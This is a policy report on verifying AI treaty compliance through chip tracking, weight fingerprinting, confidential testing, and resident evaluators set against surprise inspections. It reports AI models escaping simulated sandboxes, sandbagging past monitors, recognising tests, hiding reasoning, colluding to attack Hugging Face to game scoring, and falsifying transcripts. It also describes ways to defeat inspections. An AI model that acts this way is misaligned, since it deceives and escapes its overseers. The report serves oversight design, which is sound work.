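Koopmanschap and Barten judged that satellites could reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100 chips might cover only 2,000 square metres but need a row of cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

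One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records don't solve the problem of finding small sites either, because an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is therefore far below the size of site that anyone can reliably find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a developer tried to hide it.

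Scher and Thiergart therefore recommended tracking chips instead of buildings. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one's serial number as it left the factory, then check those records against the chips they found in data centres. If a company had bought 50,000 chips and could show inspectors only 40,000, it would have to account for the other 10,000, even if nobody knew where they were.

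The register would be weakest for chips that companies have already bought. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to a company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. A challenge inspection would help only once inspectors had an address from a whistleblower, a satellite image or a sales record.

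### Runs across several sites and owners

A developer can also split a run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warned that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. Those sites would need to exchange updates to the model, which would show up in records of the traffic between them. When two declared data centres exchange updates, the fingerprints at both ends should match, and a mismatch may mean that some of the data went to a third site.

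Several owners might also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. If 50 companies each secretly contributed 1% of their chips, inspectors who sampled 59 chips at one company would have only a 45% chance of picking one used in the run. Shavit proposed treating all the chips as a single pool. A random sample of 299 chips from the pool would have a 95% chance of including one used in the run, but inspectors would need access to all 50 companies.

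When a developer rents chips, the data centre's owner has its own records of who used them. An inspectorate should collect these separately and compare them with the developer's declarations. If the owner charged the developer for 20,000 chips in June and the developer declared 12,000, inspectors would start by asking about the other 8,000. The owner has less reason to lie than the developer, unless they are the same company or closely linked.

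A national inspectorate usually cannot enter a data centre abroad, but it could forbid developers to train models at any site whose owner refused inspections. Belfield suggested a stronger incentive, which was to let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. That would probably work better on countries that depend on imported chips than on the United States, where many of these chips are designed, or on China, which has its own chip industry.

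### Reinforcement learning and inference

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to improve existing models. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for such further training.

This method causes two problems for inspectors. First, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to the data beforehand. Shavit acknowledged that it was not obvious how to extend the proposal to such runs. Second, many of the chips may be generating attempts, which is inference. A power sensor on one of these chips could correctly indicate that the chip was doing no training, even though the chip's output was helping to train a model elsewhere in the building.

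Inspectors would need to examine both the model's weights and the data centre's outgoing traffic to tell whether chips are serving customers or running reinforcement learning. A model that serves customers keeps the same weights for days or weeks, while reinforcement learning changes them frequently, so repeated fingerprints of the weights in memory would show the difference. Most of the text generated for customers also leaves the data centre. If chips declared as serving customers produced ten times as much text as the data centre sent out, inspectors should ask what happened to the rest. A developer could attribute some of it to internal use, and inspectors could check this by interviewing the staff who supposedly used the model.

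An agreement could avoid some of these difficulties by stopping training and allowing only inference with approved models. Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026) notes that the scenario *AI 2040* recommends starting this way and adding verified training later. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but accepts that training is arguably harder to check. Cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), might eventually make inference easier to verify.

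### Keeping up with the technology

Inspection methods for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, because the weapons have changed little. AMC Insights (2026) estimated that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would have to revise their methods continually. More efficient training lets a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The inspectorate would therefore have to lower its limits on operations, which would require it to sample more chips.

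An inspectorate would also struggle to recruit. AMC Insights put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI developers. The inspectorate would not need to pay all its staff that much. Technicians can learn to read serial numbers and check seals, while a smaller group of engineers repeats parts of training runs and looks for forged records. Even if all 470 inspectors in the worldwide estimate earned $500,000, their pay would total $235 million a year.

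### Trials in 2026

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo. Amodo is building one such tool, which will intercept network traffic on a rack of H200s and recompute some of the work. Amodo also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment.

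A start-up called Lucid Computing is running a tougher test on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team is trying to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so Lucid cannot choose only the attacks its equipment can withstand.

These two projects test equipment on a few racks, not a surprise visit to a working data centre. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of people and money, and reports finding almost nobody in China working on verification for a treaty. This is a serious gap because recomputation requires machines that both sides trust, and American researchers cannot decide alone what Chinese officials would accept.

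The simplest method could be tried without new equipment. Shavit suggested in 2023 that willing companies practise physical inspections with governments and non-profit groups. Managers at one data centre could plant errors in the declarations for 5% of the racks, listing wrong serial numbers for half of those racks and false job descriptions for the other half. Inspectors would then arrive unannounced and open 59 racks chosen at random. Several visits would show how often inspectors notice each kind of error, how long a rack takes to check, and how much the work disrupts the data centre.

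## Inspecting model weights

Chip counts and job logs show how much computing a developer used, but little about the models it produced. Inspectors may want to establish four things about those models, and they don't need their own copy of the weights for any of them.

| What inspectors want to establish | What they need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company stores the weights securely | Access records and a decoy file | A thief may find a route that nobody tested |
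| Staff are using the declared model | A fingerprint of the weights | A match does not show how the model behaves |
| The model behaves as the company says | To run it on the company's machines | The model may recognise the test |
| The company has no stronger, undeclared model | Chip records, interviews and other indirect evidence | Nobody can fully prove it |

### How the company stores the weights

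Inspectors can begin by comparing the list of accounts that can read the weight files with the staff list. An engineer who changed teams six months ago may still have access. Since a company could remove names within minutes, inspectors should also ask for the access list from a random day in the past few months.

The list should include AI agents, because some agents inside a developer may be able to access the weights, according to Charnock and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to break out of simulated restricted environments. The model refused in 64% of runs. When it did try in the weakest environment, it got out without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news outlet.

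Inspectors can test the defences without accessing any model weights. They could put a terabyte of random numbers in the storage system that holds the weights, ask an employee to try to send it out, and time how long the security team takes to notice. If the company limits outgoing traffic from that system to 10 megabits a second, sending the file out would take more than nine days.

### How a fingerprint comparison works

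Like the fingerprint of a log, the fingerprint of a model is a short code that changes completely if anyone edits the file. The code is called a hash, and one common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however large the file is. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the weights from the code or to make a different file with the same code. A comparison could work as follows:

1. When the company approves a model for use, it computes the hash of the weights and sends the code to the inspectorate.
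2. During a visit, inspectors randomly choose some of the servers that are answering employees' requests.
3. A program that both sides have checked reads the weights in those servers' memory and computes their hash.
4. If the two codes match, the servers hold the declared weights.

A large model is spread over many chips, and companies often convert weights to a more compact format before using them, which changes the hash. The company would therefore have to declare a hash for each piece in each format. A mismatch also doesn't show how much the weights have changed, because one extra training step and a new model would each produce a hash unrelated to the declared one.

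A dishonest company could load the declared weights on the servers that inspectors check and answer requests with another model elsewhere. To help inspectors detect this, the company could be required to keep a reference copy of the declared model on a disconnected machine in its office. Inspectors would take a random sample of answers that employees had received and check whether the reference copy could have produced them. Small variations between chips can change a word, so a program would feed each recorded answer into the reference copy and check that it rated the words as likely. Baker and colleagues outlined ways to control these variations.

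Even a perfect match between the weights' fingerprints does not show what the model will do, because its behaviour also depends on the instructions the company gives it before each conversation, the tools it can use and any filters on its answers. A model with the same weights might help with a cyberattack on one server and refuse on another, so the company should send fingerprints of these settings too.

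### Running a test in secret

Inspectors have to run a model to find out how it behaves. The company wants to protect the weights while they do this, and the inspectors want to keep their questions secret, because a company that had seen them could train the model to give good answers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of "mutual privacy".

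One answer is confidential computing, which relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip:

1. A server sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory, so that even the server's administrator cannot read it.
2. The chip uses its key to sign a statement of exactly which software is running there. The company and the inspectorate each compare the statement with a program they have both reviewed.
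3. The company sends in the weights and the inspectorate sends in its questions. Each side encrypts its material so that only the protected area can read it.
4. The program computes the hash of the weights, runs the test, releases the hash and the score, and erases everything else.

The hash links the score to the declared model, but inspectors who receive only a score cannot read the model's answers or ask follow-up questions when one is strange.

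Cloud companies already sell confidential computing on recent Nvidia chips, but it protects much better against software attacks than against someone who can open the server. A dishonest developer would have the server in its own building. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign statements about what software a server is running, and showed how to use those keys to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

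In 2026, the technology is therefore ready for trials with a cooperative company, but it could not reliably hide inspectors' questions from a company determined to see them. Baker and colleagues proposed another option, which is to use small groups of computers that both sides physically secure. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. These could be kept offline in a locked room that needs two keys to open, one held by each side.

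### Checkpoints and internal models

A test of the finished model can miss behaviour that was visible earlier in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Partway through training, a model might write openly about gaming its training. By the end, it might still be gaming it but no longer write about it. Apollo, which tests models for this kind of deception, was very uncertain but thought it likely that scheming would be much easier to detect during training than in the finished model.

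Models' traits can change during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one training stage.

The developer could run the inspectors' tests on its own checkpoints and send back the results, or it could let inspectors test the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research prefers direct testing because inspectors can adapt their tests to what they find. Direct testing also makes it harder for a developer to edit the results. Neither method needs to delay a release, since the tests can run on saved copies while training continues.

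Inspectors should choose the checkpoints themselves and check them against the fingerprints the developer logged during training, to confirm they received the right ones. They should also ask what the developer did when it saw a problem. If it responded to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, later checkpoints might pass a test without being any safer. Apollo Research proposed that developers keep a record of each such change and what prompted it.

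Inspectors should be able to run every model in internal use, with the same tools and filters that employees have, because tests of released models miss the models that only staff use. The company should already know which models these are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has sections on unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment.

### Prepared models and models that recognise tests

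With a week's notice, a company could train a version of its model to behave well and put it on the servers before inspectors arrived. It could also tell an existing model to hide its abilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted, could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this.

An unannounced visit gives a company no time to train a special version of its model, but the company could have one ready and switch to it within minutes. A fingerprint of the model's weights, sent to the inspectorate beforehand, would let inspectors detect the switch whether or not the visit was a surprise. Surprise matters more for filters and instructions, which an engineer can change in seconds. Inspectors should also send some of their questions through ordinary employees' accounts, so that the company cannot route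 those questions to a different model.

An unannounced inspection does not help if the model itself can detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. An unannounced laboratory test would not have caught them. Researchers found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road.

In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reported on 3 December 2026. This figure, the latest published for AI models, comes from AISI and does not measure how often the model behaved differently as a result. AISI's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

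Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice called them very tentative.

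Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved them substantially, and naming the wrong purpose made them substantially worse. These findings may be compatible with the Fable experiment, because the sentence used there also hinted at the test's purpose. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, so recognising a test does not always make a model look safer.

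*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the models look better or worse.

Inspectors should take particular care to hide what they are testing for. They could take a real task from last month's logs and change one detail, for example by leaving a password where the agent can find it. They should also read logs of the model's ordinary work, much as emissions inspectors measure a car's exhaust on the road as well as in the lab.

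A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In AISI's tests without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student at most six minutes. Apollo Research (2026) has argued that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the calculations inside a model, because models can recognise tests. Inspectors could also examine these calculations on the company's machines.

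### Whether inspectors make theft more likely

A developer may object that each additional person with access could steal the weights or take a bribe from a spy. If 300 employees can copy a model and 30 inspectors gain the same ability, the risk rises by about 10%, assuming inspectors are as likely to steal as employees are.

Inspectors don't need to be able to copy the weights. They can receive a 64-character hash of the weight files from the company's staff and question the model through an account that cannot open those files. If they could take away only 10 megabytes of text per visit, which is more than a million words, they would need 100,000 visits to remove a terabyte. The limit would also make it hard to collect enough answers to train a competing model. These measures would do much less to prevent the theft of training methods, which inspectors could remember.

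The reply also depends on the inspection tools being secure. The program that computes the hash has to read the weights, so an attacker who altered the program might be able to copy them. With remote testing, attackers could also steal an evaluator's login details. Charnock and colleagues warn that compromised access could let attackers take the weights, remove safety controls or insert hidden instructions. Company staff should run the hash program on a machine that can send out nothing except the hash, and inspectors should do their tests on site.

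Inspections could also reduce the risk of theft. If a visit led the company to cut the number of employees who could copy the weights from 300 to 100, this would lower the risk far more than 30 inspectors who could not copy them would raise it.

### Proving that no undeclared model exists

Fingerprints help only with models that inspectors know about. A trillion-parameter model fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, and a company could encrypt it or keep it in another country. Inspectors cannot search everywhere, so they have to look for signs that the company trained or used an undisclosed model.

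Baker and colleagues divided this problem into accounting for all the computing in known data centres and making sure there are no hidden ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of their work over a year. The other 1% equals a year's work by 1,000 chips, which could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. That would be enough for three training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, but only about an eighth of the 10²⁶ operations at which ARI's proposed rules would begin to apply. The company probably could not use that computing to train a frontier model from scratch.

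The developer could much more easily have improved a model it already had. The same 1,000 chips could perform 10²³ operations, the draft treaty's limit for further training, in about three days, using less than 1% of the year's unexplained computing. The improved model might be stronger than the declared one in the area that worried inspectors, such as cyberattacks.

A hidden model is of little use to a company until somebody runs it, so inspectors could look for signs of use. They could check for code that no declared model was likely to have written, or ask engineers which model helped them with a recent project. A company that used the model rarely, or told only a few people about it, might leave no such evidence.

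In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that auditors could not yet feasibly rule out significant deception by an AI company. Inspectors could still report how much computing power they had failed to account for and how large a model that computing power could have trained from scratch. But they could not rule out that the company had an improved copy of a model they had already seen.

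## Resident evaluators compared with surprise visits

An inspector who visits a few times a year has to reconstruct what happened between visits from logs and interviews. Several industries avoid this problem by stationing inspectors permanently on site. In 2026, some AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that a continuous presence is better than surprise visits.

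### Resident inspectors in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The country has more than 50 plants, so this takes over 100 people. Federal regulations require the operator to give the inspectors free office space and the same immediate access to the site that its own employees have. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so residents can still walk into a control room without warning.

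Federal law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. It had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

The rules are strictest for meat. A slaughterhouse may not kill animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so production stops if the inspector leaves. Plants that only process meat usually get at least one visit per shift. Roughly 7,000 inspection staff cover more than 6,000 meat and poultry plants.

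These companies cannot choose their inspectors or send them away. AI developers that invite evaluators into their offices can do both.

### How evaluators moved into AI companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The first took place in March 2026, when David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems it used to monitor and restrict its AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available to answer questions. Rein found several new weaknesses. Anthropic received his 26-page report, but only some of his METR colleagues saw it, and only in redacted form. METR published more detailed findings in May.

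The second assessment followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 8 July, OpenAI began testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

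Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, took no payment for their six-day inquiry. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts, but they had only seven questions to answer, mostly about events between 7 and 13 July. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the three could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from their report, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

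AI agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Digital fingerprints would not have exposed this, because the entries were already false when the computer recorded them. Inspectors therefore need to consider that an agent may have falsified a record without any employee knowing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessment staff. They would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access.

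Anthropic's arrangement began first. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

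These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it allowed it and made no redactions. The power to redact still matters, because Anthropic used it on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

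### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two also plan another test of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.
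- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the calculations inside models, is monitoring training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

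Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This gives employees less privacy than torture-prevention inspectors offer the people they interview, because asking OpenAI to confirm a statement could reveal who made it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he argued that the scheme fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

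OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considered plausible. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. Transluce called its pilot a first step and said that it and OpenAI intended to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

The evaluators can also tell the public about the limits on their work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described as essential. Apollo has already used this right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

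### The argument for a continuous presence

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay at a developer continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Their main reason is that AI companies change quickly. A developer may give its agents new tools or alter its monitoring at any time, so the findings of a three-week assessment can soon become out of date. Resident evaluators can examine such changes as they happen and retest a weakness until the company has fixed it. They also learn how the company's systems work, and they can start investigating an incident without first negotiating access.

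The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. About six days passed between the agents' first message and the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated. Inspectors who made 12 visits a year on random days would have an 18% chance of being there during any given six-day period, and they would still have to notice the attack. Surprise would not have helped, because OpenAI could not have hidden something it didn't know about.

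Testing a finished model before release would not have helped either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that the incident arose much earlier in development. But resident evaluators might also have missed the worst of the attack, since hundreds of agents joined it on 11 July, a Saturday. They would need automatic alerts and somebody on call at weekends.

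Charnock and colleagues see some advantages in unannounced visits. Evaluators are more likely to observe normal conditions, and they can check whether the conclusions of a planned review still hold. Staff may also behave better throughout the year if a visit could come at any time. Even so, for developers that cannot yet host evaluators continuously, the paper recommends scheduled reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. It gives several reasons for caution about surprise:

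- A developer needs time to vet evaluators, prepare laptops and arrange supervision.
- Staff may have to drop other work, and the company might have to pause or modify a large training run.
- Developers may be less willing to accept surprise visits voluntarily.
- Surprise adds little when a company could not easily manipulate the evidence anyway.

Vetting inspectors and preparing their accounts in advance would solve most of the practical problems. The third objection would matter much less if a law required companies to admit inspectors.

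The fourth objection is correct for some kinds of evidence. A company that knew when evaluators were coming would struggle to change how a model behaved throughout a training run, but it could forge approvals or tell employees what to say. The argument for continuous assessment also assumes that resident evaluators will see what matters and report it frankly, which has not always happened in other industries.

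### What residents can miss

In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's London office lost more than $6 billion on complex bets linked to companies' debts. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had omitted important information about the trades from its reports to the OCC. Examiners questioned the bank more closely after newspapers wrote about the trades. The OCC's roughly 65 resident examiners at the bank had far more legal power than any AI evaluator has today, but they relied heavily on the bank's own reports.

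Residents can also get used to warning signs. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a centimetre of steel lining in that spot. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and its own review found that the agency had known about several symptoms, including filters that kept clogging with rust, but had not put them together. A visitor seeing those filters for the first time might have asked more questions, but might also not have known what normal filters looked like.

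Personal relationships are another problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to study its supervision of banks. He found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him they had noticed this within three weeks of starting the job. An evaluator who eats lunch with a safety team every day may find it hard to write that the team did poor work.

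Other industries have rules to try to limit such relationships. The NRC has generally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock et al. suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, and regular reviews of their findings by colleagues who do not work at the developer. But new evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, and few people have the necessary skills. Seven years would be far too long in an industry that changes this quickly. A limit of one or two years, with new people joining every few months, would keep some experience in the team.

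A resident team may improve behaviour just by being there, as accreditation surveyors seem to have done in American hospitals. But those surveyors stayed only briefly, and employees who see the same six evaluators every day might either keep taking extra care or stop noticing them. No study of AI companies has tested this.

The most serious weakness of voluntary arrangements is that the developer can end them. A developer about to do something its evaluators would condemn could restrict their access or let the agreement expire. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry could then visit immediately, before the developer had time to finish.

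### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Soon after Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) argued in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it was not independent, had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

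This criticism has partial answers. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports a month after Gyges wrote, and it agrees that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so it meets the financial condition for this work. Companies do give it access and free use of their models. Charnock and colleagues add that excluding everyone with connections to AI companies would be impractical, because so few people have the expertise, and recommend that evaluators disclose their connections and manage any conflicts.

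None of this prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement or choosing a different evaluator. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the choice of evaluator matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers changed several things:

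1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid each auditor a fixed fee from a common fund.
3. They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles such as soot. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so reporting improved not just because the researchers hired better people. Factories that received the new audits also reduced their pollution.

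The experiment introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The measurements also had a right answer, unlike many judgements about AI. Two teams may honestly disagree, for example, about whether a model is trying to deceive people.

METR refuses payment, but this addresses only part of the problem that the economists found in Gujarat. An organisation that studies frontier models needs access to them, so the threat of losing access could influence its reports much as the threat of losing a fee influenced the auditors. Goodfire has even more reason to keep OpenAI satisfied, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

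To reduce this pressure, the inspectorate could assign evaluators to developers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all large developers. A second organisation could repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests. With only a handful of qualified organisations, the assignments would be somewhat predictable, but a company could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

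### Combining residents and surprise visits

A law could require developers to admit both residents and unannounced inspectors. Residents can tell the inspectorate which records are worth reading and which teams have changed their practices, so inspectors would spend less time working out where to look. A separate experiment in Gujarat suggests that this guidance could matter a lot. The same four economists worked with the state regulator to add randomly chosen inspections at some factories, roughly doubling the number of visits. Pollution hardly fell, largely because the extra visits found few of the extreme polluters that the regulator was likely to punish. An AI inspectorate should therefore choose some visits using information from residents and others at random. The random visits would also make it harder for a company to tell when a resident had prompted an inspection.

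The unannounced inspectors should come from a different organisation than the residents, who should not know when a visit is coming. Residents work among the company's staff, who might guess that a visit was near if a resident suddenly cancelled a holiday. A separate team could also check the residents' work. If it found a serious problem that had existed for months, the inspectorate would need to find out whether the company had hidden it or the residents had overlooked it.

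Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The same is true of inspectors who visit without warning. With enough access, resources and influence, evaluators and inspectors could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Best done by | Reason |
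|---|---|---|
| Following a model's behaviour during training | Residents | The work takes weeks and requires knowledge of the company's systems |
| Checking that the company has fixed a known weakness | Residents | They can retest it after every change |
| Finding problems that the company has not noticed | Residents | Nobody is hiding anything, so time and familiarity matter more than surprise |
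| Checking whether staff follow the rules on an ordinary day | Surprise visitors | Staff may know the residents' habits and prepare for them |
| Checking chips and declared jobs at data centres | Surprise visitors | Residents mostly work in offices, and visits can cover many sites |
| Checking the residents' own work | Surprise visitors | The residents may have become too close to the company |
| Investigating an incident | Both | Residents can start at once, and outsiders can ask why nobody prevented it |
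| Interviewing staff | Both | Some employees will trust a familiar evaluator, and others will prefer a stranger |
| Comparing logs with their fingerprints | Both | Residents can check every day, and visitors can repeat a random sample |

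## Refusal, reporting and consequences

A company can refuse to let inspectors in, or let them in and then stop them from publishing what they find. The bodies that inspect prisons and nuclear sites have faced both problems, and none of them can force entry.

### Three refusals

In May 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Samples that inspectors took at its Yongbyon nuclear centre suggested that it had done so at least three times, so it might have had much more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the earlier work.

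On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, calling them military facilities. The IAEA's Board gave it a month to comply. On 12 March, North Korea instead announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council on 1 April. On 11 May, the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

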